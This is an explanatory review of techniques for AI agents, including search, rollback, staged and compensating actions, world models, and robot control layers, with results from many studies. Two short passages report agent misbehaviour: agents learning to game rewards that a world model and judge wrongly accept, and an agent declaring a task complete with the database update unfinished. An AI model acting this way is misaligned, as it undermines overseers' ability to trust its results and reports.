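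| Version of the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 74 |
| With checks that block invalid actions | 83 |
| With several varied candidate actions | 85 |
| With ordinary tree search | 80 |
| With safer backtracking and better selection of actions | 93 |

More than half of the total gain came before tree search, and ordinary tree search made the results slightly worse. The final version generated more than three times as many actions as the basic agent. With 155 tasks, differences of a few tasks may be due to chance.

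Searching over subgoals can work better than searching over clicks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-MCTS*, have a model propose steps such as "filter the results by price", while another part of the agent works out the clicks. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses the option with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *Q* is the option's average score so far, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to the current state, and *c* sets how much the search favours options it has rarely tried. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has tried one option eight times, with an average score of 0.6. It has tried another option twice, with an average of 0.5. Their values are 1.14 and 1.57, so the search tries the second option again even though its average is lower.

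With GPT-5-mini, searching over subgoals solved 55.3% of WebArena tasks, compared with 45.8% for the same method applied to single actions. It also needed 28% fewer interactions with the websites. Widening the search tree helps much less. *HyperMCTS* (2026) compares four tree-search methods on shopping tasks, and increasing the number of branches from three to six raised accuracy by at most one point for any of them.

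Good instructions can make search almost unnecessary. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, gave agents a tutorial for each of 360 OSWorld tasks. At every step, the agent proposed three actions and a judge chose one. In some runs, the harness first tried each action in a virtual machine, gave the judge real screenshots of the results, and restored the machine.

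With Qwen3-VL-32B, the tutorials raised the success rate from 47.4% to 57.4%. Adding the real results of actions, up to three steps ahead, raised it only to 58.0%. The judge often failed to recognise progress or a finished task, even with the real screenshots. Trying actions did help agents without a tutorial. But these tutorials were unusually good, because 69% of them were close to finished plans, which another AI model had written for the specific task after receiving a screenshot of the starting point.

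For coding agents, starting again may work better than returning to a saved state. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 five times on each of five difficult command-line tasks, with a million tokens per run. In one version, the agent made up to three fresh attempts. In the other, it made one attempt, and up to two new agents then continued from promising snapshots. Agents solved the task in 17 of the 25 runs with fresh attempts and in 6 with snapshots.

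A snapshot also preserves mistakes, and the new agents tended to build on them. They received the machine without the first agent's understanding of it, so they spent many tokens working out what had already happened. The harness also chose snapshots poorly because it counted signs of activity, such as edited files, which don't show that the work is correct.

Snapshots did better on a task that Graviet and Shah designed so that important progress was stored in a database outside the project's files. Agents that started from a full snapshot succeeded in 4 of 5 runs. In the other run, the agent declared the task complete without finishing the database update. Agents that started from scratch, or from a copy of the code changes alone, never succeeded. The experiments were small and used an inexpensive model.

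### What a snapshot can't restore

A snapshot restores only what it contains. DeltaBox, for example, can undo changes in its own sandbox but not changes the agent has made to a remote database. If restoring a snapshot also erases the agent's record of what it did outside the sandbox, the agent may pay a bill twice or send a customer a second e-mail that contradicts the first.

Other people's changes also cause problems. If a team shares a database, restoring yesterday's copy would erase everything the others have done since. If the database isn't restored, the agent's saved pages may be out of date, and a plan that depended on the last free meeting room may no longer work. Logins also expire, so a restored browser may show a full shopping basket after the shop has ended the session and released the items.

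Dihan and colleagues deal with some of these cases. Before going back, their agent repeats the earlier actions in a second browser tab and compares each page with the version it saved. If a page has changed, the agent gives up on that branch and leaves the main tab alone. On a site that changes constantly, every check may fail, and then the agent can only move forward.

Their agent also postpones actions that might make lasting changes. It flags these in advance using simple signs, such as a click on a button that isn't labelled "search" or "back". After the action, it checks what kind of request the browser sent. If the request submits or deletes data, the agent treats the action as destructive, discards all its saved states and starts a new tree from the current state. Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive. This caution takes some time, but missing a destructive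 action would usually be worse.

### Dry runs, staged changes and compensating actions

When an agent can't undo an action, it may still be able to find out beforehand what the action would do. In a *dry run*, a program reports the changes it would make without making them. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that the real command would delete. The program itself produces the report from the current state, so the report is usually more reliable than a model's prediction. But many tools have no such option, and the state may change before the real run.

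Another approach is to *stage* changes, preparing them but holding them back until the whole task is ready. In *Atomix*, when the agent sends an e-mail, the transaction software queues it, tells the agent it is queued, and sends it only if the rest of the task succeeds. In a test with 500 e-mails that should have gone out and 500 that shouldn't, the software sent all of the first group and none of the second. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) similarly checks the combined effects of a task before releasing any that the agent can't undo.

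Staging relies on someone having correctly labelled the e-mail tool as irreversible. It also can't help if a later step depends on the result, because nobody will reply to a message still in the queue.

The remaining option is a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that records the inputs and results of each step and uses them to determine what to reverse. But Zhu and colleagues stress that a compensating action is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can also fail. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that SagaLLM also relies on a language model to find the right compensating action for each tool, and the model may invent one. It is safer for the tool's developer to specify the action.

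These methods are still uncommon in research on agents that run continuously. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back.

### Rebooking a trip

The order of steps can matter as much as the ability to undo them. Suppose a traveller has a Friday flight to a client and would prefer to fly on Saturday, but wants to keep the Friday flight if that isn't possible. The prices in this example are invented.

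| Step | Type | How to undo it | Careless order | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for Saturday flights and hotels | Reversible | Nothing to undo | 2 | 1 |
| Hold a seat on a Saturday flight | Reversible | Release it for free within 24 hours | 4 | 2 |
| Book a hotel for the new dates | Reversible at a cost | Cancel for $30 | 5 | 3 |
| Pay for the Saturday flight | Reversible at a cost | Get a refund, minus $60 | 6 | 4 |
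| Cancel the Friday flight | Final | The airline won't restore the booking | 1 | 5 |
| E-mail the client the new arrival time | Final | A correction can't unsend the first message | 3 | 6 |

An agent might cancel the Friday flight first because the refund will help pay for the new one. If there is a 20% chance that the Saturday flights are full and, independently, a 10% chance that no hotel has a room, the chance of losing the old trip without getting a new one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. If replacing the Friday flight costs an extra $400, the expected loss is $112. The client may also have received the wrong arrival time.

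In the better order, the agent finds out about the flight and the hotel while it can still back out for free. Even after step 4, it can return to the original plan for $90 by getting a refund for the flight and then cancelling the hotel. In general, an agent should start with steps that are likely to fail and cheap to undo, and leave steps that are final and unlikely to fail for last.

The best time to ask the traveller for approval is just before step 4, when the agent knows the full price but has not yet paid for the flight. If the traveller takes two days to answer, the hold on the seat will have expired and the agent must check the flight again. After payment, the agent should confirm that the airline has issued the new ticket before it cancels the old one. Restoring a snapshot at that stage would not help, because it could erase the agent's record of the purchase without cancelling the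 new ticket.

Some airlines let customers change a flight in a single operation that either replaces the old booking or leaves it untouched. If the airline offers this, the agent should use it once the hotel is booked, because it removes the risk of ending up with no flight.

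## Models that predict what software will do

When an agent can't undo an action, do a dry run, or try the action in a copy of the environment, it can still use a world model to predict the result. An agent can also practise on a world model instead of a real website. So far, the evidence that world models help is much stronger for practice than for choosing actions.

### What the model predicts

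Suppose an agent is on a shop's page for a printer and considers clicking "Add to basket". A world model can predict the result in several forms:

- A description of the change, such as "the basket now holds one item and a confirmation appears".
- The structure of the next page, usually as an *accessibility tree*, the text outline of headings, buttons and fields that browsers provide for screen readers.
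- A picture of the next screen. Some models generate the image directly, and others write code that a browser turns into one.

A description is short but may leave out something important, such as a $20 warranty that the shop also added. An accessibility tree can include the warranty but may run to hundreds of lines that mostly repeat the old page. A picture suits agents that work from screenshots, though they can misread a predicted screen just as they can a real one.

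World models learn from recorded steps, each consisting of a page, an action and the page that followed. Training makes the recorded next page more probable by reducing −log *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Nobody has to label the data, because the page the website returned serves as the label.

In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a program that clicked, typed and selected things at random on websites to collect 3.1 million actions, with screenshots from before and after each one. A large model compared each pair of screenshots and described what had changed. The researchers then trained a smaller one, Dreamer-7B, to write these descriptions from the first screenshot and the action alone.

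*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) added more purposeful data because random clicking rarely completes a task. Crawlers recorded 293,000 random sequences of steps, agents that set their own goals recorded 38,000, and agents with assigned tasks recorded 94,000. The full training set has 1.06 million sequences, including ordinary chat and pages converted to other formats.

Both teams removed failed steps, and Xiao and colleagues also removed steps that changed nothing on the page. This filtering removes network errors, but also examples of clicks that have no effect. That may be one reason why, as Xiao and colleagues report, their model's predictions are too optimistic and tend to favour whatever the agent is trying to do.

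More data can't fix every prediction error, because identical screens can hide different states. An empty form looks the same whatever is on the clipboard, but the result of pasting into it depends on what was copied. In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 800 pairs of cases in Android apps with the same screen and the same next action but different outcomes. A model that receives only the screen and the action must make the same prediction for both cases in a pair. If the two cases are equally common, a model of any size can be right at most half the time.

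Giving models the history of earlier steps helped only partly. Even when the history stated what an operation had done, the models sometimes assigned the effect to the wrong object.

### Propose, predict, judge, act

Gu and colleagues used predictions to choose actions in a system called WebDreamer. In one example on a shopping site, it works like this:

1. Propose: GPT-4o suggests several actions and then filters out irrelevant ones. The remaining candidates are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box.
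2. Predict: for each candidate, the world model describes how the page would change. To look further ahead, the system proposes an action on the predicted page and predicts that result too.
3. Judge: GPT-4o scores each predicted outcome from 0 to 1, on the scale that Koh and colleagues used for tree search, and the system averages several predictions and judgements. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8.
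4. Act: the agent clicks "Electronics" on the real site, and the process starts again from the page that actually appears.

If the agent returns to the real page after every action, a bad prediction can spoil one choice, but the next prediction starts from a correct page.

The table shows the share of tasks each version completed. The agent without lookahead took the first action it proposed, and the agent with tree search tried actions on the site itself.

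| Test | No lookahead | WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicting | WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B predicting | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | 17.6% | 23.6% | 21.9% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks | 26.0% | 37.0% | 35.0% | not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks | 20.2% | 25.0% | 24.0% | not feasible |

The last two tests use live websites, which nobody can reset, so tree search couldn't be used. On the tests where both could run, tree search solved slightly more tasks than WebDreamer but took much longer. Shopping tasks took an average of 88 seconds without lookahead, 179 with WebDreamer and 786 with tree search.

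Some of WebDreamer's gain could have come just from comparing several actions. Gu and colleagues checked this by having the judge score the proposed actions directly, without predictions. This helped a little, but much less than the full system. The judge was an ordinary model with no training for the job.

### The price of looking further ahead

Following three candidate actions for three steps each takes nine predictions per decision. The agent must also propose the second and third actions in each predicted future, which adds six model calls, and judge the three outcomes, which adds three more. The total is 18 calls per decision, or 360 for a 20-step task. If the agent considers three actions on every predicted page instead of one, it needs 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 predictions per decision instead of nine.

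Accuracy also falls with each step. If each prediction is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all three predictions in a three-step future are right 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. An agent comparing three such futures relies on nine predictions, which are all right only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of the time.

In practice, prediction errors aren't independent or equally serious. Getting an advertisement wrong on a predicted page usually doesn't matter, but predicting the wrong page can make every prediction that starts from it wrong too.

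WebDreamer did best when it looked only one step ahead. Looking two or three steps ahead was worse, but still better than not looking ahead at all. The main cause was that, when predicting further steps, the model often proposed useful actions that the predicted page didn't offer. Every predicted future then seemed to be going well, so the judge couldn't tell them apart.

### Rejecting every candidate

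WebDreamer carries out the best candidate action even if all the candidates look bad. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), if no predicted outcome reaches a set score, the model that proposed the actions receives the judge's reasons and proposes new actions. The world model can also give it advice before the first proposal.

With Qwen3-VL-Plus as the underlying model, this system completed 24.5% of the 233 VisualWebArena tasks. WebDreamer and an agent without lookahead both completed 22.7%. On 300 tasks on live sites, it completed 16.0%, compared with 14.7% for WebDreamer and 12.7% for the agent without lookahead. In each test, it completed about four more tasks than WebDreamer.

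Shen and colleagues also added the two features one at a time on a set of 56 tasks. The score rose from 32.1% to 33.9% and then 35.7%, which is one more task solved each time. Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

This version of correction is limited as a safety measure because the agent can't refuse to act. After a fixed number of rounds, it carries out the best action found so far, even if the score is still too low. A deployed agent could stop and ask the user at that point.

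### Learning to tell outcomes apart

An agent choosing between two buttons needs to know how their results differ, but it doesn't need a full copy of either resulting page. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* describes a way to train a model directly to predict that difference.

The world model receives a page and an action and writes a prediction in any form. A second model, the matcher, then receives the prediction and two real pages, one the true result and the other the result of a different action on the same starting page. The matcher doesn't receive the task, the starting page or the action. The world model gets a reward if the matcher picks the true result, so the world model learns to include whatever makes that result recognisable.

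This training needs records of different actions taken from the same page. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) obtained them by combining 2,839 recorded attempts that passed through some of the same pages. This gave 7,730 branching points and 30,920 pairs of outcomes.

On new pairs, the matcher picked the right page 80.8% of the time with the trained model's predictions, 74.5% with Dreamer-7B's and 70.2% with those of an 8-billion-parameter WebWorld model. Guessing would give 50%. The trained model started as Qwen3-8B, which scored 62.9% before training. When the researchers instead used the same data to train Qwen3-8B to write out the whole accessibility tree, the score fell to 47.8%, so its predictions no longer helped the matcher tell outcomes apart.

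The predictions also helped a complete agent. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, GPT-4o completed 13.9% of tasks when it proposed one action at a time, 21.8% when it proposed five and chose among them, and 28.5% when it also had the predictions. A little over half of the gain came from choosing among several proposals, and the rest from the predictions.

### Practising on predicted pages

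An agent that practises on live websites may buy things, change accounts or run into limits on how often it can visit. A world model can take the website's place. The agent writes an action and the world model writes the next page, so the action doesn't affect any real website or account.

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method for reinforcement learning. Its world model was GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, further trained on recorded web steps. The model first describes what an action changes and then applies that description to the current page, so it doesn't have to learn to reproduce everything that stays the same.

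The agent was a much smaller model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, that had already learned from recorded web tasks. Each practice attempt began on a page from one of these recordings and lasted at most five steps. A model then judged whether the agent had completed the task and gave a reward of 1 if it had and 0 if it had not. The trainers replaced half of the practice attempts with real recordings of successful attempts.

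On WebArena, which runs working copies of websites, training raised the agent's success rate from 15.8% to 31.0%. Two other methods built on Llama-3.1-8B scored lower: reinforcement learning from recorded exploration of working websites reached 26.7%, and an agent that used a world model only to choose actions reached 22.4%.

The skill carried over to live websites too, though the gain was smaller. Across 13 sites, the success rate averaged 35.4%, compared with 28.5% for the starting agent. The rate rose on 12 sites but fell from 14.1% to 11.2% on GitHub.

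These gains depended on real data. Agents that practised only on predicted pages ended up worse than they started, but they improved clearly when about 40% of the attempts were real recordings. Those recordings came from the collection the agents had already learned from, so the gain didn't come from new demonstrations.

The world model's training also mattered. When the ordinary version of GPT-oss-120b replaced the trained world model, the agent reached 20.9% on WebArena and 28.6% on live sites. The live-site score was almost the same as the starting agent's, so practice against a world model without that training did not help on real websites.

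Practice worked best with attempts of four to five steps, perhaps because the world model's errors accumulate over longer attempts. When an action changed only part of a page, the model's prediction matched the recorded change 97% of the time. About 36% of actions led to a new page, and Ding and colleagues found that 12% of those predictions were completely wrong. Counting the other 88% as right gives an overall accuracy of about 94% per step. At that rate, about 72% of five-step attempts would be free of serious errors, but only about half of ten-step attempts would be.

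Xiao and colleagues instead used WebWorld to produce examples for agents to imitate. They start with a task such as booking a flight to London on 15 March and remove the details, leaving "book a flight to somewhere on sometime". An agent works on this vague task in the simulated web, and a model uses the attempt to write a specific task that fits the pages WebWorld produced. The agent then tries the specific task, and only successful attempts become training examples.

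After training on 8,000 of these examples, Qwen3-8B's score on WebArena rose from 9.8% to 20.7%, and Qwen3-14B's rose from 15.1% to 24.3%. Neither model improved on the group of tasks outside shopping, GitLab and Reddit. Still, WebArena's sites are working software, so most of what the agents learned on predicted pages was useful on real ones.

Using WebWorld to choose actions helped much less. On a set of simple web tasks, an agent scored 64.3% without lookahead, and with WebWorld's predictions it scored 65.5% with GPT-4o as the judge and 67.5% with GPT-5. Xiao and colleagues conclude that world models are more valuable for producing training data than for lookahead.

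An agent can learn bad habits from a world model that predicts success too often. If a predicted shop accepts every discount code, guessing codes will seem to work. During practice, the agent can also learn to game the reward by finding actions that the world model and the judge wrongly accept. Mixing in real recordings gives some protection against both problems.

### Perfect predictions and a tutorial

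If agents need better predictions to choose well, perfect predictions should help a lot. The tutorial study that Nguyen and colleagues at Oregon State University published in November 2026 tested this by using the real results of trying each action as perfect predictions.

To get these results, the harness copied the running machine, including its memory and disk, into three virtual machines and carried out a different one of the three proposed actions in each. The agent could then continue for up to two more steps in each copy. After the judge compared the screenshots, the agent carried out only the first action of the best sequence on the main machine. Fewer than 1% of the copied states differed from what the main machine later showed, mostly because web pages had changed, for example by showing different advertisements.

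The table shows the success rates on OSWorld with a limit of 50 steps. In every row, a judge chose among three proposed actions.

| Information given to the agent | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutorial or predictions | 32.5% | 47.4% | 65.1% |
| Tutorial | 46.8% | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| Tutorial and three steps predicted in text | 39.3% | 52.3% | 71.4% |
| Tutorial and three perfect steps | 47.5% | 58.0% | 72.3% |

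The tutorial added 6 to 14 points, depending on the model. Three perfect steps added at most 1.3 more points, and none of those gains was statistically significant. Text predictions made the two Qwen3-VL models worse, partly because the predictions contained invented details.

Tutorials helped even more in a second test, with 169 tasks in scientific software. They raised Qwen3-VL-32B from 18.3% to 40.2%, and three perfect steps raised it to 42.4%. The difference between 40.2% and 42.4% was not statistically significant either.

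Perfect predictions helped agents that had no tutorial. With Qwen3-VL-32B, two steps of perfect predictions raised the OSWorld success rate from 47.4% to 50.6% under a 50-step limit, and from 43.8% to 48.0% under a 15-step limit. One step of perfect predictions made almost no difference. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test three steps without a tutorial.

Written predictions were less useful here as well. WebDreamer's method changed the score by −3.7 to +0.1 points, and a newer method, R-WoM, changed it by +0.4 to +2.0 points.

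Lookahead also helped when a tutorial was incomplete. In one task, the agent had to go to Neptune in Celestia, an astronomy program, within five steps. The tutorial said to select Neptune and then press G, right-click or double-click. Pressing G didn't work because the tutorial left out a click that the program needed first. The agent without lookahead pressed G and ran out of steps before it could try the alternatives. The agent with lookahead tried all three on copies of the machine, found that only the right-click worked, and finished in four steps.

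### Why the judge didn't use what it was shown

Nguyen and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, classify 2,116 failed attempts in which the judge had received real future screenshots. The most common problem was misjudging whether the task was complete, which often made the agent stop too early. The second most common was misjudging progress, such as choosing an action that had already failed even though the screenshots showed it failing again.

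A more accurate world model can't solve this problem, because the screenshots were already real. The researchers suggest that world models should also predict how much progress a future state represents, and that judges need to reason better about future states. In *WM-R1* (2026), Han and Qian use reinforcement learning to train agents to reason with predictions.

Agents also have trouble deciding when to ask for a prediction. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes agents that could call a world model as a tool. Many seldom called it, even when it would have helped, and larger or more capable models called it less. When agents did call it, they often considered only one possible future or followed their own reasoning instead of the prediction.

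Training a model to judge an agent's possible actions can make predicting the next screen unnecessary. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recorded phone tasks to score possible actions from the current screen alone. It scored an action that matched the recording above one that didn't 95.7% of the time, compared with 77.5% when the agent's own confidence was used as the score. They also trained a version that received a predicted picture of the next screen, and its result differed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

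On complete phone tasks, the judge without predictions raised success rates by 5.8 to 16.4 points, depending on which model proposed the actions. It also outperformed lookahead with a world model. Tang and colleagues argue that a world model should get credit only for what its predictions add to a good judge.

In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, predictions did help a trained judge, which seems to contradict this result. The judge picked the best of five web actions 55.8% of the time without predictions and 72.7% of the time with predictions from the discriminative model. But this judge was trained only to name the better action. WebArbiter, a judge of similar size trained to reason before answering, reached 74.6% without predictions. So predictions can make up for a weak judge, but training the judge better may work just as well.

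### What the tutorial study leaves open

The study by Nguyen and colleagues is strong evidence that more accurate predictions would not have helped these agents much when they had a tutorial. It is weaker evidence about other agents, because all the judges came from one family of fairly small models and none had been trained to compare futures. Tang and colleagues trained their judge, but they gave it imperfect predictions of a single step. Lookahead has the best chance of helping when a trained judge has accurate predictions several steps ahead, and neither study tested that combination.

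The tutorials also contained much of the plan, because a different and possibly stronger model had already worked out what to do and written most of them. Tutorials are a realistic way to help an agent with common software, but this would be harder with a company's private software if there were no instructions online for the tutorial writer to find.

The study also isn't evidence against having agents practice in world models. DynaWeb and WebWorld used such practice to improve the agents themselves, which then worked without needing predictions.

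The best argument for lookahead is that it might prevent harm, which success rates barely measure. In OSWorld, an agent can often recover from a bad click within its 50 steps, and only the final state counts toward its score. An accurate warning is more useful when someone's agent is about to delete a shared folder.

Such a warning needs a world model that predicts more than the next screen, because deleting a folder and hiding it can look the same there. The model must also raise few false alarms. Suppose 1 action in 200 is destructive, and the model flags 80% of destructive actions and 5% of harmless ones. In 1,000 actions, it would catch 4 of the 5 destructive ones and raise about 50 false alarms. That could work if each alarm led to an automatic check, but a user who had to answer about 54 alarms might soon approve the actions without reading the warnings.

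## How acting with a body differs from acting in software

A robot and a software agent can run the same language model and repeat the same cycle of acting and observing. The robot also has *embodiment*, which here means a physical body through which it does all its sensing and acting. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to include on-screen avatars and smart glasses but not agents that exist only on the web.

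### From tool calls to motor commands

When a harness runs `write_cell`, the call succeeds or fails, and the agent can usually take its time before making the next one. A robot's actions follow one another without a clear break. A raised arm without brakes starts to drop as soon as its motors stop pushing, so even holding it still takes a steady stream of commands. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) includes this continuity in its definition, which covers systems that act on the physical world "through continuous feedback".

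Each command is a list of continuous numbers, such as a target angle for each of an arm's seven joints. A controller then turns each target into a torque (a twisting force), often with a rule like

*τ* = *P* · (*q*₁ − *q*) − *D* · *v*

where *q*₁ is the target angle, *q* is the present angle and *v* is the speed at which the joint is turning. *P* sets how hard the motor pulls towards the target, and *D* sets how strongly it resists motion. Suppose the target is 0.5 radians, and the joint is at 0.4 and turning towards it at 1 radian per second. If *P* is 80 and *D* is 2, the torque is 8 − 2 = 6 newton-metres. A few milliseconds later the angle and speed have changed, and the controller calculates a new torque.

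A humanoid standing on two legs shows why these corrections have to be frequent. If we treat it as a weight on top of a rigid leg one metre long, a small uncorrected tilt grows in proportion to cosh(3.13*t), where *t* is the time in seconds. A tilt of 1 degree is still about 1 degree after 20 milliseconds, but it reaches 11 degrees after one second, and half a second later the robot is falling over.

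Continuous actions also have advantages. Small errors usually have small effects, although a millimetre can matter when plugging in a cable. A robot hand that is a millimetre off will still grasp a cup, whereas a software agent that gets a cell reference wrong by one row overwrites the wrong figure. This smoothness also helps with training. With a smooth world model of a robot, the trainer can calculate how a slightly larger or smaller movement at each step would have changed the total reward, while an agent that learns tool calls from a final score only learns how well the whole attempt went.

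In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) used this method to teach a simulated humanoid to walk on rough terrain. The policy was trained in the world model for about one second at a time, starting from states recorded in a physics simulator. It reached its target with one-eighth as many simulator steps as FastSAC, a fast method that doesn't use a world model. In software, there is no action halfway between `read_range` and `write_cell`, so a trainer can't calculate a slope between two tool names in the same way.

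### Three layers of control

A language model that takes ten seconds to answer can't keep a robot upright. Robot builders therefore divide the work between layers that run at different speeds. Grid Robotics (2026), in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, describes three:

| Layer | What it produces | Time per decision or update |
|---|---|---|
| System 2: reasoning | The next subtask, and a judgement of whether the last one worked | Several seconds to tens of seconds with a leading general-purpose model |
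| System 1: skills | Target positions for the joints or the hand | 5 to 200 milliseconds |
| System 0: body control | Motor commands that follow the targets and keep the robot balanced | 1 to 20 milliseconds |

Suppose a user asks a robot to find the red cup and bring it to the dining table. System 2 divides this into locating, grasping, carrying and placing the cup. It calls a grasping skill from System 1, which uses the camera images to update the hand's target position many times a second. System 0 drives the motors. When the skill finishes, System 2 checks that the hand is holding the cup before it starts the next subtask.

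The skill layer often contains a *vision-language-action model*, which is trained on robot data to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Boston Dynamics runs one on its Atlas humanoid at 30 updates per second. The robot company Figure describes a faster version in *Introducing Helix 02*, with a skill layer that sends 200 sets of joint targets per second and a body controller that runs 1,000 times per second. The body controller is a small neural network with 10 million parameters, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. During a single ten-second decision, the robot gets 2,000 new sets of targets and 10,000 rounds of motor commands.

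Speed is one reason to put a language model at the top. Another is that it mostly has the kind of knowledge the top layer needs. It has read a lot about where people keep cups, but almost nothing about how much torque a particular elbow motor needs. In *Helix*, Figure presents its robot model as a way to turn this general knowledge into movement, so users can ask for a new skill in words instead of giving hundreds of demonstrations. Knowledge at this level also transfers between bodies. Grid Robotics gives the example of looking in the drawer before the cabinet, which can be a good plan for many different robots.

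The division isn't strict. A language model can skip the skill layer and send hand positions directly to the body controller, or write a program that carries out several movements, but in both cases the fast loop still has to run underneath.

### An interface in the model's own medium

Grid Robotics attributes much of the success of software agents to four conditions: an interface in the model's own medium, checkable outcomes, abundant data, and environments that are easy to copy and reset. Physical robots at least partly lack each of these.

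A coding agent reads files and error messages as text and acts by writing text, which is what its model learned to do in training. A robot must infer the state of its surroundings from cameras and other sensors, which are noisy and can't show what is behind an object. Mass, friction and contact force don't appear in a picture. People rely on touch for much of this, and start to tighten their grip about 74 milliseconds after an object begins to slip. Some robots now have touch sensors, and Figure reports that its robot's fingertips detect forces as small as three grams.

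The numbers in a robot's command also need a frame of reference. "Move 30 centimetres forward" depends on which direction is defined as forward. If the camera's forward direction differs from the arm's by 10 degrees, the hand ends up 2 × 30 × sin 5° ≈ 5.2 centimetres from where it should be, enough to miss a cup. A schema can't catch this error because the command itself is valid.

Grid Robotics proposes two substitutes for the missing text interface. The harness would keep a running estimate of the state, with the source and age of each item, and every skill would have a description of its units, frame of reference, limits and expected effects. This would help, but the estimate can still be wrong.

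Computer-use agents also work outside their model's main medium, because they get screenshots instead of text. They were far behind coding agents in 2025, but the best ones now do browser-based office work almost perfectly. An awkward interface can therefore slow progress without preventing it.

### Outcomes that can be checked

A coding agent can run a test suite in seconds and get the same result each time. This helps it correct its work and provides a reward for reinforcement learning that is easy to compute. Grid Robotics cites a rule of thumb from Wei (2025) that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

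A robot can carry out a grasp exactly as commanded and still miss the cup. Grid Robotics therefore separates four questions: whether the robot accepted the request, whether the movement has ended, whether it had the intended physical effect, and whether that effect is what the user wanted. Software agents sometimes face the same questions, as when a billing service accepts a charge but the reply gets lost. But the agent can usually look up the charge in the billing service's records, whereas a robot has to look at the cup to find out whether the grasp worked.

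For robots, the usual substitute for a test suite is a model that judges success from images, but these models tend to label unclear cases as successes. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts at a task. If the model labels every success correctly but also labels 10% of the failures as successes, 9 of the 19 rewarded attempts will be failures. Training would then reinforce near misses that look like successes on camera.

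Being too strict is also expensive. Grid Robotics cites an estimate that once false alarms exceed 2.0% to 3.3%, the unnecessary stops and resets cost more than even an ideal detector would save. It recommends using judges with known error rates, but someone has to measure those rates for each kind of task.

### Abundant data

Programmers have published code for decades, and AI developers can download it to train models. OpenAI trained its original Codex model on code from 54 million public repositories. Training data for robots must include what the robot sensed and the commands it received, and very little data on the internet includes both.

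*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the work of collecting such data by hand. Fifty people in North America, Asia and Europe spent twelve months recording 76,000 successful demonstrations with 18 copies of the same robot arm. They steered the arm with the controllers of a virtual-reality headset. For each new scene, they moved the robot, positioned and calibrated its cameras, and listed possible tasks. They typically recorded up to 100 demonstrations, or about 20 minutes, before moving on.

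The result was 350 hours of data from 564 scenes, equal to only about two weeks of continuous recording. Demonstrations averaged 17 seconds, and collectors averaged seven hours each. Adding this data to training improved robot policies by 20% on average compared with earlier methods and datasets.

Robot datasets have grown quickly since then. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) combines nine open datasets with over 11,000 hours of demonstrations, including more than 3,600 generated in simulation. More data helps. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), success on a set of unfamiliar manipulation tasks rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of training data to 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. Some of this gain may come from extra computation, which the comparison didn't hold fixed.

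Developers also train robot models on video of people using their hands, filmed from the person's own viewpoint, which is much easier to collect than robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes the growth from over 20,000 hours of video in the EgoScale project to a million in Dyna-2. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports that success on four real-robot tasks rose with each addition of human video, up to 7,831 hours, while the amount of robot data stayed fixed.

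Robot data is still useful when a model has also trained on human video. *Motus2* (2026) compares models on five tasks that need skilled fingers, such as screwing in a light bulb, with 20 attempts at each. All the models received the same final training on the target robot. The model without human video never succeeded, the model with it succeeded 51% of the time, and adding more robot data raised this to 84%. Part of the reason may be that video doesn't record how hard a person pressed or gripped.

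The data gap is therefore large but shrinking. A company with many working robots could shrink it further by recording what they do, much as DeepSeek turns its employees' failure reports into new training tasks for software agents.

### Environments that are cheap to copy and reset

A developer can start thousands of copies of a software environment and restore any of them after a failed attempt. But when a real robot spills a jug of water, someone has to dry the table and refill the jug. Developers sometimes train the robot to reset the scene itself, and a person helps when it fails.

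In simulation, robots get most of the advantages of software. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to walk on slopes, stairs and uneven ground in under 20 minutes. They simulated 4,096 robots at once on a single graphics processor. A robot that fell started again immediately. Robots that crossed their patch of ground moved to a harder one, and those that covered less than half the required distance moved to an easier one. The stairs, for example, had steps from 5 centimetres high at the easiest level to 20 at the hardest.

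The training involved 1,500 policy updates. Each simulated robot made 24 steps before each update, at 50 steps per simulated second, so it practised for 12 minutes in total. Together the robots practised for 819 hours, which would have taken a single real robot 34 days without a break.

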